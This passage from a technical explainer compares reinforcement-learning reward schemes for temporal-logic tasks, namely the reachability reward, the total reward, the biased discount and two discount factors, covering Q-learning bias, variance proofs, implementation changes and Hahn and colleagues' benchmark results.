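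In the patrol task, γ must stay above about 0.9987, as under the reachability reward. Lowering γ also shrinks the difference between the safe and risky routes, so noise can reverse it more easily. At γ = 0.999 the safe route earns 83.5 and the risky one 81.9, a difference of 1.6 instead of 10.

Designers could also cap the entries. Because they choose ζ, they know that no correct value exceeds 1/(1 − ζ). In the example, a cap of 2 would stop the growth and leave the same proportional error as under the reachability reward. Capping takes a small change to the algorithm. However, if overestimation pushes the entries for two routes up to the cap, the table no longer ranks them.

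Smaller learning rates reduce the noise itself. In the risky loop, lowering α from 0.1 to 0.001 reduces the standard deviation of the entry from about 23 to 2.2, which is small enough to tell the routes apart most of the time. But the entry then needs about 100,000 successes to get 63% of the way from 0 to its correct value. Hahn and colleagues expect that containing the overestimation at their discount factor would require an extremely small learning rate.

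But learning rates that shrink too fast can preserve an early error. In the roulette experiment, van Hasselt also tried 1/n^0.8, which is ten times as large as 1/n after 100,000 updates. The estimated value of a bet was about $9.60 with the larger rate, compared with $22.65 with 1/n. The true value is a loss of about five cents, so the larger rate helped but still left a large error.

### Two tables instead of one

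Double Q-learning, van Hasselt's own remedy, keeps two tables, A and B, and updates one of them at random after each step. To update A, the algorithm looks up which action has the highest entry in A for the next state, but takes that action's value from B:

new A(s, a) = (1 − α) · old A(s, a) + α · (r + γ · B(s′, best action according to A))

Updates to B work the other way round. The two tables learn from different experiences, so an action that looks good in A through luck has probably not had the same luck in B. For two actions with a true value of 0 and errors of +1 or −1, the update still selects the action with the higher entry in A, but that action's entry in B averages 0. In the example with actions a and b, suppose luck has raised the entry for a to 2 in A, but the entry in B is 0.5. If the agent takes b and updates A, the entry for b moves towards 0.5 instead of 2. Later updates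 can also lower it.

In the roulette experiment, double Q-learning got close to the true values much sooner than Q-learning. Van Hasselt also mentions preliminary tests in a small grid in which Q-learning did even worse at higher discount factors, while double Q-learning was almost unaffected. This would matter for the total reward, which needs γ very close to 1.

The estimates can now be too low instead of too high. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, and table A picks the worse one a fifth of the time, the value from B averages 0.8 instead of 1. Van Hasselt proves that such estimates are never too high on average in a single step and are too low whenever A might pick an inferior action. *Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging* (2024) argues that users can control neither the overestimation of Q-learning nor the underestimation of double Q-learning, and proposes a method with an adjustable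 bias. The two estimators are harder to keep separate with neural networks. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes Double DQN, the common neural-network version, as only a partial remedy.

Double Q-learning converges under much the same conditions as Q-learning, including a γ below 1, so convergence isn't guaranteed for the undiscounted total reward either. The second table also doesn't reduce the noise from the random stop. The target for a success still has a standard deviation of about 10, and each table gets only half the updates.

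### Policy-gradient methods with a baseline

A policy-gradient method that learns from whole-episode returns cannot have this upward bias, because it never takes a maximum over estimates. But its updates are subject to the full variance of the return. Such methods usually subtract a baseline, an estimate of the average return, and make an action more probable only if its return was above that average. If the patrol robot picks its route by coin toss, the average return is 95, and subtracting it roughly halves the variance of each update. The remaining variance comes from the random stop, which happens after the robot chooses its route, so a baseline fixed in advance cannot remove it.

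A critic, a second learned function that estimates the value of each state, can remove more of the noise. The method scores the robot's choice by the estimated value of the state it leads to, without waiting for the run to end. With a correct critic, the safe route always scores 100, and the risky route scores 100 or 0, with a standard deviation of 30. The ratio of the noise to the difference between the routes is then the same as under the reachability reward. The critic still has to learn from targets that include the random stop, but it needs no maximum if it only evaluates the current policy.

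### Tests after 2020

Hahn and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the total reward is not well suited to Q-learning, and left open whether other algorithms could make better use of its density. A later comparison that also used Q-learning was more favourable. In *Mungojerrie* (2023), Hahn, Perez and colleagues trained an agent to steer two robots safely across a slippery grid to a goal. They set ζ = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, deliberately kept training short, and tried many combinations of learning rate and exploration rate, with ten runs for each.

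With some of these combinations, the total reward consistently produced policies that did the task with probability 1, but the reachability reward did not do so with any of them. The learned values were too low everywhere under the total reward, and sometimes too high and sometimes too low under the reachability reward. Both results fit the pattern of less noise early and more noise late. Short training ends while the entries are still rising, before the noise and the overestimation have had much effect. However, the experiment covers only one task and does not show whether the advantage lasts with longer training.

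Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, tested the total reward with other algorithms. They combined five reward schemes with Q-learning, double Q-learning and SARSA, which uses the value of the action the agent takes next instead of the highest value. In one of their two environments, one action leads to the goal with probability p and the other to a trap with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. The agent cannot tell the actions apart until it has seen one of these moves, which takes 1,000 attempts on average at p = 0.001.

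All 15 combinations needed more samples as the environment became harder in this way. Yang and colleagues wanted to show this dependence and did not rank the schemes, so their results do not settle whether double Q-learning makes the total reward competitive. The results do show a limit on how much dense rewards can help, since a reward for every success cannot help before the first success.

Neither comparison includes a policy-gradient method. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (2023) reports experiments with PPO, a widely used method of this kind, in three environments with continuous movement. But its scheme discounts later rewards at each success instead of stopping the run at random, so its results provide little evidence of how PPO would perform given the variance of the total reward.

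## A discount applied only after a success

On the safe patrol route, the robot does the same thing in every run, but its return under the total reward varies widely because the run stops at random. The third scheme of Hahn and colleagues, the biased discount, has no random stop. The agent still earns +1 for every accepting transition, but each one multiplies all later rewards by ζ. Other steps don't reduce later rewards.

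The first success is therefore worth 1, the second ζ, the third ζ², and so on. A run with n successes returns

1 + ζ + ζ² + … + ζⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − ζⁿ) / (1 − ζ)

and a run with infinitely many returns 1/(1 − ζ). At ζ = 0.99, the safe patrol route returns exactly 100 every time. The risky route returns 100 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, an average of 90.

The simple reward also gives +1 per success, but its discount applies at every step, so a slow loop has a lower return than a fast one. Under the biased discount, the tenth success is worth 0.99⁹, or about 0.91, whether it comes after ten steps or ten thousand. The rewards are equally dense, but the speed of an endless loop no longer affects its return.

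### The same expected return as random stopping

For every policy, the expected return under the biased discount equals the expected total reward. To prove it, let qₙ be the probability that a run without random stops contains at least n accepting transitions. Under the total reward, the run must also survive the n − 1 chances to stop that come before the nth accepting transition. It therefore gets that far with probability

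pₙ = ζⁿ⁻¹ · qₙ

The expected total reward is p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …, as the last section showed, which is now

q₁ + ζ · q₂ + ζ² · q₃ + …

Under the biased discount, the nth accepting transition happens with probability qₙ and, if it happens, adds exactly ζⁿ⁻¹ to the return. The expected return is again the sum of qₙζⁿ⁻¹ over all n ≥ 1.

In their shorter account, Hahn and colleagues explain that the weight of each reward equals the probability that the run would not yet have stopped. *Approximating Fixpoints of Approximated Functions* (2025) similarly treats the ordinary discount factor γ as a probability of 1 − γ that the system stops at each step. The biased discount applies this idea only to successes.

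The biased discount has the same expected return as the other two schemes, so it is faithful above the same threshold for ζ. It also shares their weakness in short runs, where the faster risky route yields more reward.

### Why the return is less noisy

Hahn and colleagues list lower variance as an advantage of the biased discount but do not prove it. The idea behind their theorem on equal expected returns (Theorem 3) leads to a proof.

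Imagine drawing a run in two stages. The first stage determines everything the robot does, as if the run never stopped. The second stage goes through the successes in order and decides at each one, with probability 1 − ζ, whether to stop there. Suppose the first stage produces a run with n successes. Averaged over the possible stops, the three returns are:

- total reward: (1 − ζⁿ) / (1 − ζ)
- reachability reward: 1 − ζⁿ
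- biased discount: (1 − ζⁿ) / (1 − ζ), with nothing to average, because the stops play no role

The biased return of a run is therefore the average of its total return over the random stops. Multiplying the biased return by 1 − ζ gives the average of the run's reachability return over the same stops.

The law of total variance splits the variance of a random quantity into two parts. The first is the variance of its average once the outcome of the first stage is known. The second is the average of the variance that the second stage adds. For the total reward, this gives

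variance of the total return = variance of the biased return + average variance due to the stops

The last term cannot be negative, so the biased return is never noisier than the total return. The same argument shows that, on the same scale, it is never noisier than the reachability return.

The table compares the three schemes at ζ = 0.99, with the total and biased returns multiplied by 0.01 to match the scale of the reachability reward. The last column shows the route, described in an earlier section, that has twenty successes and then ends in a trap.

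| | Risky route | Safe route | Twenty successes, then a trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return, all schemes | 0.9 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Standard deviation, reachability reward | 0.30 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Standard deviation, total reward | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation, biased discount | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

On the two patrol routes, the biased discount makes rewards dense but does not lower variance compared with the reachability reward. A run with infinitely many successes always reaches the target eventually, so the random stop affects when the reward comes but not its size. The biased discount lowers variance only in runs with finitely many successes, where the reachability reward depends on chance and the biased discount gives a fixed amount.

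No choice of ζ removes the standard deviation of 0.30 on the risky route, because it comes from the environment. An algorithm still needs many runs to learn how often that route fails.

In Q-learning, the learning target for a success becomes 1 plus ζ times the next value. Both schemes with random stops have the same average target on this scale, but they add noise around it. The biased discount avoids this noise, which leaves nothing random in the two patrol loops. The Q-values there rise smoothly, though no faster on average, and noise cannot make an action look better than it is.

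Under the biased discount, which has no random stop, a run on a good route never ends by itself, so a method that learns from whole-episode returns has to cut it off. The run must contain 459 successes to keep the missing rewards below 1% of the return. On the safe route, that takes 917 steps, compared with an average of 199 steps per run under the total reward. The longer runs are still worthwhile here, because the method needs far fewer of them to tell the routes apart. A bootstrapping method can use shorter runs if it treats each cut as an interruption rather than the end of the task.

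### An earlier scheme with two discount factors

In 2019, Bozkurt and colleagues had already proposed a scheme that discounts successes more heavily than other steps. Their automaton marks accepting states instead of accepting transitions. In an accepting state, the agent receives a reward of 1 − γ_B and the discount factor is γ_B. In every other state, it receives no reward and the discount factor is γ, which is closer to 1.

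The reward of 1 − γ_B only sets the scale. An agent that succeeds at every step earns

(1 − γ_B) · (1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1

so the values can be read as approximate probabilities of doing the task.

Both factors have to approach 1, but γ has to do so faster. The exact condition is that

(1 − γ) / (1 − γ_B)

goes to 0 as γ goes to 1. One way to meet it is to set 1 − γ_B to the square root of 1 − γ, so that γ = 0.9999 goes with γ_B = 0.99.

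A loop with n empty steps between successes shows why the condition is necessary. From a success onwards, its value is

(1 − γ_B) / (1 − γ_B · γⁿ)

When both factors are near 1, this is approximately 1 / (1 + n · R), where R is the ratio in the condition. If R is small, every loop is worth nearly 1, however slow. If R stays at 1, a loop with one empty step between successes is worth only about half.

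The patrol task has such a loop on the safe route. With γ_B = 0.99, the risky route is worth 0.9 at every γ, because its loop contains no empty steps. If γ is also 0.99, the safe route is worth only 0.50, so the risky route is wrongly ranked higher, as it is under the simple reward. The safe route is worth more than the risky one when γ exceeds about 0.9989. At γ = 0.99999, the value Bozkurt and colleagues used, the safe route is worth 0.999.

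The factor γ_B has to approach 1 so that successes on the way to a trap add little to the value. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that, when both factors approach 1 in the required way, the value of every policy approaches its probability of doing the task. They then use an argument about the smallest gap between two policies to show that the scheme is faithful.

### Two robots in a grid

Bozkurt and colleagues tested the scheme with Q-learning on two simulated robots, using γ_B = 0.99, γ = 0.99999 and 100,000 episodes. Each robot moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to either side with probability 0.1. During training, they lowered the exploration rate and the learning rate from 1 to 0.1 and then to 0.001.

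The first robot had to reach one of several safe cells and stay there, without ever entering an unsafe one. The automaton has 4 states and the product has 80. Episodes started in a random state and lasted 100 steps. The shortest way from one corner to a safe cell would take the robot into an unsafe cell with probability 0.2, but the learned policy takes a detour and completes the task with probability 1. The estimates for two cells next to unsafe ones remained inaccurate, and the reward scheme's lower variance does not help there because the noise comes from the robot's slips.

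The second robot works in a nursery. It has to keep checking on a baby and returning to its charger while avoiding a danger zone. When it leaves the baby, it hits the wall with probability 0.1 and wakes the baby. If the baby wakes, the robot must notify an adult; otherwise it must go straight to the charger without disturbing the adult. The formula has six parts, and its automaton has 47 states, which gives a product of 940 states. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps.

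Bozkurt and colleagues show the learned policy for the four automaton states that the robot visited most often. In these states, the robot behaves as the formula requires, going to the adult when the baby is awake and to the charger otherwise. The study shows that plain Q-learning with two discount factors can handle a task with many conditions. But Bozkurt and colleagues report no success probability for the nursery task and do not compare their scheme with any other, so it is unclear from the experiments how much of the result is due to the reward scheme.

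### A separate job for each discount factor

Hahn and colleagues show that the two schemes are closely related. Suppose an algorithm uses the biased discount and applies its ordinary discount factor γ at every step. A success then multiplies later rewards by ζ · γ, and any other step multiplies them by γ. With γ_B = ζ · γ, this is the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues, except that the rewards differ by a constant factor.

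Hahn and colleagues consider their version an improvement because it separates two concerns. The factor ζ translates the task into rewards, and it alone makes the scheme faithful. The learning algorithm uses the factor γ to make the entries converge. The proof that the scheme is faithful therefore does not depend on γ, and a method that converges without an ordinary discount could omit γ.

The separation also gives an order for setting the parameters. Bozkurt and colleagues write the discount for successes, γ_B, as a function of γ. Hahn and colleagues suggest choosing γ_B first and then a γ close enough to 1 to go with it. The learning rate comes last, because Q-learning finds the right values if the learning rate goes to 0 for a fixed γ and γ then goes to 1, but not if the limits are taken in the opposite order.

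Separating the parameters simplifies the proof and makes the purpose of each clearer, but in practice a designer still has to tune them together, as under the reachability reward. Raising ζ without changing γ can make the safe route suboptimal again.

*Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* uses the biased discount under another name and adds a bound for a given ζ. Let O be the largest expected number of successes, over all policies, in runs that fail. The policy with the highest return then has a probability of doing the task that is at most

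2 · ln(1/ζ) · O

below the best possible. With O = 20 and ζ = 0.99, the loss is at most 0.40. The inequalities in the proof support half this figure, because successes before a failure can only raise a policy's return above its correct value, never lower it.

The bound requires O to be finite. This is guaranteed in a finite environment if the policies choose one fixed action per state, but not for a robot with continuous movements. For such a robot, there may be no largest number of successes that a policy can achieve before it fails. The paper points out that a computer with finite precision can represent only finitely many policies, which makes O finite, but O might still be far too large for the bound to be useful.

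### What has to change in the code

The biased discount fails the last of the criteria for a good scheme, compatibility with off-the-shelf algorithms. In Q-learning, the change affects one line:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · (r + d · best Q in s′)

where d replaces the constant γ. It is ζ · γ after an accepting transition, γ after any other transition, and 0 if the episode ends there.

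The discount generally has to depend on the whole transition, not only on the state the agent leaves. When the charger robot from the first section takes the road from the hall, it reaches the charger half the time, which is a success, and otherwise stays in the hall. A discount attached to the hall would be the same in both cases. Bozkurt and colleagues can attach their discount to states because their automaton has a separate accepting state for the robot to pass through.

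*Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) describes a simulated taxi that receives a penalty for every step and has to pick up a passenger and deliver them. The designer sets the discount to 0 at the pickup to treat it as the end of a subtask. When the discount depended on the state of being at the pickup point with a passenger on board, the taxi learned to leave that state and re-enter it forever, because each re-entry removed all later penalties from the total. When the discount depended on the act of picking up the passenger instead, the taxi completed the trip.

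White also shows that a discount per transition makes the end of an episode a special case. An episode ends where the discount is 0, so the algorithm needs no separate rule for it. Much existing code already comes close to this, because it multiplies the next value by 0 when a flag marks the end of the episode. Replacing that flag with the number d is a small change, but every part of the algorithm that uses γ needs the same treatment:

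- **Replay buffers.** Deep Q-learning stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly. Each record normally contains the state, the action, the reward, the next state and the end flag. It now also needs d, or enough information about the automaton to calculate it.
- **Returns over several steps.** Some algorithms add up the rewards of several steps before they use an estimate. They must multiply the individual values of d instead of taking a power of γ.
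- **Advantage estimates.** PPO and similar methods estimate how much better an action turned out than the critic expected.

The usual advantage estimate uses the discount twice. With V for the critic's estimate and λ for a setting between 0 and 1, the new formulas are

δₜ = rₜ + dₜ · V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Aₜ = δₜ + dₜ · λ · Aₜ₊₁

The first line computes the surprise in one step, and the second adds the surprises of later steps with decreasing weight. If a programmer changes only the first line, the critic learns the right values but the advantage weights what happens after a success incorrectly.

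If all rewards come from this scheme, the algorithm can work out d from the reward, because the reward is 1 for accepting transitions and 0 for all others. This stops working if the program rescales the rewards or adds a bonus for progress.

The environment can also supply the discount, if its interface has a place for it. Gymnasium, the widely used successor to OpenAI Gym, has no discount field. A designer can put the discount in the dictionary of extra information that each step returns, but standard algorithms will ignore it. DeepMind's dm_env interface has a discount field in every time step, and algorithms written for dm_env typically multiply this discount by their own γ. With such an algorithm, a designer may be able to implement the biased discount by changing only the environment.

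### Paying smaller rewards instead

Shrinking the rewards instead of changing the discount would avoid all these changes, but it does not work for Q-learning because the same action in the same state would earn less each time. The agent would earn 1 for its first success, ζ for the second and ζ² for the third, so the return of a complete run would be the same. But in the risky loop, with γ = 1 and α = 0.1, every run that avoids the trap would add about 10 to the entry, which would grow without limit.

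A policy-gradient method that uses whole-episode returns and no critic avoids this problem because it does not store a value for each state. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* calculates the return following a given step by discounting each success according to the number of successes since the start of the run. Shrinking the rewards in the environment produces the same returns, so the algorithm needs no changes. However, late steps have little influence on learning. At ζ = 0.99, everything after the 459th success carries less than 1% of the total weight.

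The same paper adds hypothetical experiences from other automaton states to the training data, much as Olivieri and colleagues do. Whether a movement counts as a success depends on the automaton state, so the program must calculate both the reward and the discount separately for each hypothetical step. The extra data clearly sped up learning in every test environment except a driving simulator.

The total reward uses random stopping, which requires changing only the environment but adds noise that the algorithm must average out. The biased discount removes that noise but requires changing every place where the algorithm discounts. In a short Q-learning program, the biased discount is clearly better. In a large library with a constant γ, the reachability reward may be a reasonable compromise, because it needs no new code and is no noisier than the biased discount when runs either succeed forever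 or never succeed.

### False values when γ equals 1

Since γ has to be so close to 1, one option is to set it to exactly 1. This discounts only successes, the pure form of the biased discount, and removes the patrol task's threshold for γ. Bozkurt and colleagues warned that learning might then settle on a suboptimal policy. Several later works still allow γ = 1, including the eventual-discounting paper and Shao's thesis.

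In the Bellman equation, the value of a state equals the reward there plus the discounted average value of the next state. Bootstrapping methods look for values that satisfy this equation. With γ = 1, the correct values always satisfy it, but false ones may as well, as Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*.

Their example has three states. From the first, one action leads to an accepting state and the other to a state that is not accepting. The agent then stays where it is forever. With γ_B = 0.99, the equation for the accepting state is

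V = 0.01 + 0.99 · V

and its only solution is 1. For the other state, there is no reward and no discount, so the equation is

V = V

which any number satisfies. If the algorithm settles on 2, it prefers the action that makes success impossible.

Xuan and colleagues prove that the false solutions disappear if the value is 0 in every trap, meaning a set of states that contains no accepting state and that the agent never leaves under the given policy. The equation then determines all the other values. The discount at successes gives the accepting states a unique value, and the remaining states get theirs from the states they lead to. For γ below 1, the equation has only one solution even without this condition.

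The condition is hard for a model-free algorithm to check because the algorithm has no information about which states form a trap. One solution is to start all values at 0, so that the values in a trap stay at 0. Xuan and Wang (2024), in *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward*, prove that this works for a fixed policy when the transition probabilities are known and each update uses exact averages.

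With γ below 1, every update shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of γ. With γ = 1, one update may not shrink it at all, because most states have no discount. But every state outside a trap can reach either a success or a trap, so after enough updates the discount at successes affects all of them. If n is the number of non-accepting states outside the traps and ε is the smallest positive transition probability, then n + 1 updates multiply the largest error by at most

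1 − (1 − γ_B) · εⁿ

Xuan and Wang illustrate this with a chain in which state c leads to b, b leads to a, and a leads back to b. Only a is accepting. At γ_B = 0.99, the largest error starts at 1 and takes three updates to fall to 0.99, because the improvement has to pass from a to b and then to c. After that, it falls by 1% every two updates. The formula guarantees a 1% reduction every three updates, which is close to the actual rate. With ten non-accepting states and ε = 0.1, however, it guarantees a reduction of only one part in a trillion every eleven updates, which is enough to prove convergence but gives little information about its speed.

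### When the policy changes during learning

Xuan and Wang left open whether the result extends to Q-learning. Extending it is difficult because the policy changes as the agent learns. A set of states that the old policy would have left can become a trap under the new one, and by then the values of those states are no longer 0.

The do-nothing example from the earlier sections shows that this can happen. Without random stops, action a is a success that leads back to the start or into a dead end with equal probability, and action b leaves the agent where it is. With ζ = α = 1/2 and γ = 1, the true value of the start state is 4/3. Four returns to the start in a row, which have probability 1/16, raise the entry for a from 0 to 1.37. If the agent then keeps trying b, the entry for b rises to nearly the same level and never falls again. Further streaks like this push it towards 2.

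If all entries start at 0, a learning target is at most 1 + ζ/(1 − ζ) = 1/(1 − ζ), so with ζ = 1/2 no entry can exceed 2. Under the total reward, the entries in the same example grew without bound. The biased discount limits the error, but the learned values can still be badly wrong, because 2 is what an agent would earn if it were certain to do the task, and in this example every policy fails.

In *Exact Model-Free Policy Iteration for Co-safe LTL Planning*, Xuan and Wang (2026) propose a method for tasks that a finite run can complete. The method avoids false values while the policy changes. It evaluates one policy at a time, first estimating the policy's values with an ordinary discount. These estimates are too low, but they are positive exactly where the policy has some chance of reaching the target. The method then fixes the value at 0 wherever the estimate is below a small threshold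 and learns the remaining values without a discount.

Afterwards, the method changes an action only if another one is strictly better. This rule excludes the do-nothing action, which is never better than the current one. Xuan and Wang prove that such changes create no new traps among the states with a positive value, and that the method reaches an optimal policy after finitely many changes if it compares the actions' values exactly.

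Their test, a grid with a product of 60 states, also shows that an ordinary discount can rank a worse policy above the best one. At γ = 0.95, the best policy has a discounted value of 0.017, because its route is long, and a worse policy has a value of 0.404. The best policy's true probability of success is 0.780, and the worse policy's is 0.675. The method used γ = 0.95 only to find the states with no chance of success. It identified all 18 such states under the final policy and reached the best possible probability of success after seven policy changes.

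The threshold still depends on the unknown environment. The test used 0.001. At γ = 0.95, a state at least 135 steps from the target has a discounted value below that, so the method would wrongly treat it as hopeless. The method also needs a simulator that can try any action in any state. For an endless task such as the patrol, a designer would first have to add a target state, and the random jumps to that target would bring back the noise that the biased discount removes.

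## The schemes compared in one experiment

The reachability reward, the total reward and the biased discount rank policies in the same order, so theory alone cannot show which one an algorithm learns from fastest. Hahn and colleagues (2020) timed Q-learning with all three and with the simple reward, which is not faithful but often works in practice.

### 207,900 training runs

The comparison covers eleven small tasks, including riskReward, deferred, the grid of 25 cells and the traffic network from earlier sections. Others are versions of two textbook exercises: a frozen lake where the agent slips and a grid where wind pushes it off course. The products of environment and automaton have between 8 and 462 states. The best policy succeeds with probability 1 in all tasks but frozenSmall, where it succeeds with probability 0.823.

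A scheme can look bad merely because the algorithm's settings don't suit it. Hahn and colleagues therefore ran a grid search, which tries combinations of hand-picked values. They varied the exploration rate, the learning rate, whether the learning rate shrinks during training, the number and length of the episodes, and ζ. They trained three times with each combination, for a total of 207,900 runs and more than 100 days of processor time. That is 1,575 combinations for each scheme on each task, if they were divided equally.

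They kept γ at 0.99999 throughout, though they report very similar results with lower values. They treat the biased discount and the two discount factors of Bozkurt and colleagues as one scheme.

### A value filter and a success filter

For each scheme and task, Hahn and colleagues looked for the fastest combination that worked. A user who has no description of the environment can tell whether a combination worked only from the Q-table, so the researchers first applied a value filter. It keeps a combination if its average learned value for the starting state is within 5% of the maximum, which they also estimated from the learned values.

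They then used the model checker to calculate the true success probability of the learned policies, and kept only the combinations whose average was within 1% of the best possible probability.

The value filter can fail if some tables overestimate. Suppose the correct value is 1 and most combinations learn it, but one learns 3.5. The filter then takes 3.5 as the maximum, keeps only values above about 3.3, and discards every correct combination. Hahn and colleagues point out this weakness themselves.

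The table gives the time in seconds of the fastest combination that passed the value filter. Where that combination failed the success filter, an arrow points to the fastest one that passed both filters.

| Task | Product states | Reachability reward | Total reward | Biased discount | Simple reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| twoPairs | 16 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 1.23 |
| riskReward | 8 | 0.05 → 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.07 → 0.07 | 0.97 |
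| deferred | 41 | 0.11 | 0.04 → 0.23 | 0.12 | 1.43 |
| grid5x5 | 75 | 1.56 | 6.97 → 7.34 | 0.46 | 20.69 |
| trafficNtk | 462 | 0.09 → 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.13 → 0.14 | 2.11 |
| windy | 240 | 3.34 → 3.64 | 29.37 → 35.18 | 1.14 | 18.64 |
| windyKing | 256 | 1.02 | 20.55 → 20.69 | 1.30 | 36.77 |
| windyStoch | 260 | 42.94 → 52.28 | 56.57 | 4.28 | 67.55 |
| frozenSmall | 48 | 0.29 → 0.48 | 0.83 → 1.08 | 0.38 | 8.74 |
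| frozenLarge | 192 | 0.94 | 6.47 → 8.98 | 2.08 | 25.34 |
| othergrid6 | 352 | 1.06 → 1.17 | 5.31 → 12.77 | 1.70 | 44.58 |

The value filter picked a combination with a bad policy in six tasks for the reachability reward, seven for the total reward, two for the biased discount and none for the simple reward.

### One task separates the two fastest schemes

Among combinations that passed both filters, the reachability reward was faster than the biased discount in seven of the eleven tasks. On frozenLarge, for example, it took 0.94 seconds, compared with 2.08 for the biased discount. The biased discount was faster in the other four tasks, by a factor of 12 on windyStoch. By the geometric mean of the time ratios, the reachability reward took about 25% longer over all eleven tasks, but it was not slower over the ten without windyStoch. Hahn and colleagues conclude that the two schemes perform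 similarly, and the table supports this conclusion.

WindyStoch is almost the same size as windyKing and differs mainly in having random wind. The reachability reward took 51 times as long on windyStoch as on windyKing, and the biased discount took about three times as long. Perhaps low-variance rewards help most when the environment is noisy, but this comparison covers only one pair of tasks.

The biased discount has a clearer lead in how far a user can trust the learned values. The value filter picked good policies more often with it, which Hahn and colleagues attribute to its lower variance. In four tasks the filter picked a bad policy with one of the two schemes but not the other, and each time it was the reachability reward. If both schemes were equally prone to this, all four cases would still involve the same scheme one time in eight, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

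### Dense rewards with random stops

The total reward combines the dense rewards of the biased discount with the random stops of the reachability reward, so comparing it with each scheme helps separate the effects of density and variance. Adding dense rewards to the reachability reward while keeping the stops made learning slower in ten tasks and no faster in the eleventh. Removing the stops from the total reward while keeping the rewards dense made learning faster in ten tasks. These results suggest that variance affected learning speed more than density did.

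Hahn and colleagues suggest that the denser reward may well guide the agent, but that inaccurate value estimates cancel the benefit. Some learned values were about 3.5 times too high.

However, the value filter exaggerates the difference. Under the reachability reward and the biased discount, the learned values level off near the correct one, so many combinations pass the filter. Under the total reward, the values keep rising towards the largest overestimates, and only the few combinations near the top pass. Hahn and colleagues offer this as an explanation for the total reward's long times. The table therefore doesn't show when the total reward first led to a good policy, which may have been much earlier.

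### How the simple reward passed

The simple reward was the slowest scheme in ten of the eleven tasks, but every combination that the value filter picked for it had a good policy. On riskReward, this was possible only because Q-learning had not yet converged to the risky route.

The size of the values makes this plausible. At γ = 0.99999, the risky route is worth 90,000 and the safe one about 50,000. With a learning rate of 0.1, an entry in the risky loop that starts at 0 needs about a million updates to get 63% of the way to its final value. The chosen combination finished in 0.97 seconds, which is roughly 180,000 steps at the speed Hahn and colleagues measured in their 2023 experiments. Incomplete learning makes it possible for the safe route to come out ahead, but it doesn't explain why that happened.

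The simple reward's long times are also partly due to the value filter. Values under this reward were still rising when training stopped, so the filter favoured combinations with a lot of training. These probably also had the most time to find a good policy.

### What the fastest time measures

A user who tries a handful of settings cares about how many of them work. The fastest of perhaps 1,575 combinations shows only how well a scheme can perform after near-perfect tuning, and finding that combination required a model checker and a supercomputer. The learned values levelled off, which means that many different combinations reached the right value. This is better evidence that the reachability reward and the biased discount are easy to use.

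With only three runs per combination, an unreliable one can pass the success filter by luck. Suppose a combination learns the best policy in half its runs and otherwise learns one that succeeds with probability 0.9. It passes only if all three runs learn the best policy, which happens one time in eight. If many such combinations were tested, some would probably pass, and one of them might have the fastest time. Differences such as 0.05 against 0.07 seconds mean very little, especially as the times also depend on which numbers and lengths of episodes were tested.

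The choice of tasks favours the reachability reward, whose known weakness is that rewards become rare when ζ is close to 1. In ten of the eleven tasks, some policy succeeds with probability 1, so a best policy ranks first under every ζ. The search could therefore pick a lower ζ, with more frequent rewards, and still find a good policy. Only frozenSmall might in theory require a ζ near 1, and the biased discount was slightly faster on that task.

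All the results come from tabular Q-learning. The largest product has only 462 states, so the agent can visit every state many times. The experiment does not test how the schemes perform with neural networks, which have to generalise between states.

### Later tests with Mungojerrie

Hahn and colleagues ran the experiment in Mungojerrie, their own program for testing reward schemes. The user supplies an environment and either an automaton or a temporal logic formula, and the program trains an agent and checks the learned policy. Version 1.1 comes with over 100 test tasks. It offers Q-learning, double Q-learning, SARSA and a variant of Q-learning for average rewards, all for finite environments.

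In the program's documentation, Hahn and colleagues describe default settings for handling runs that stop too early. When an episode reaches its length limit, the program treats this as an interruption, not as the end of the task. Under the reachability and total rewards, it also restarts the step count at every success. The default limit of 30 steps therefore never interrupts a patrol robot in either loop, and each run there continues until the random stop.

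The 2023 comparison on the slippery grid favoured the total reward over the reachability reward, the opposite of the 2020 search's result. It consisted of 32,000 runs and took about 79 hours of processor time. Hahn and colleagues judged the policies by their true success probability and applied no value filter. The result is consistent with the suspicion that the filter in the 2020 search made the total reward look worse than it was, although the 2023 comparison left out the biased discount.

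The same paper shows that the choice of automaton can matter a great deal, even when the reward scheme stays the same. The task is F G x ∨ G F y, meaning "x forever from some moment on, or y infinitely often". The agent enters one of two long chains at random. In one it sees mostly x for a while and then only y, and in the other the reverse. One automaton lets the agent commit too early to "x forever". Another, which Hahn and colleagues call forgiving, lets it undo that commitment when y appears.

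They trained with two discount factors for 20,000 episodes and averaged 1,000 runs for each variant. With the first automaton and a table that started at 0, the agent needed more than 20,000 episodes to learn the best policy. The documentation gives a similar example. With an automatically generated automaton, the policy had a success probability of 0.5 after 5,000 episodes and 1 after 10,000, while 700 episodes were enough with a handmade one. The 2020 table lists only one automaton per task, so it cannot show how the choice of automaton affects training time.

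Yang and colleagues, who also used Mungojerrie, proved a limit that applies to every reward scheme. In their example from an earlier section, each attempt tells the two actions apart with probability p. To have a chance of at least 1 − δ of learning a near-optimal policy there, any algorithm needs at least

ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

attempts. For a 90% chance, that is 16 attempts at p = 0.1 and 1,609 at p = 0.001.

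### A test with fixed settings

Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, compared their own method with the reachability reward and the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues. They also used tabular Q-learning, but they kept the learning rate and the exploration rate at 0.1, ran everything 100 times, and tracked the true success probability during training. Their measurements are closer to what a user would experience than the fastest time from a large search.

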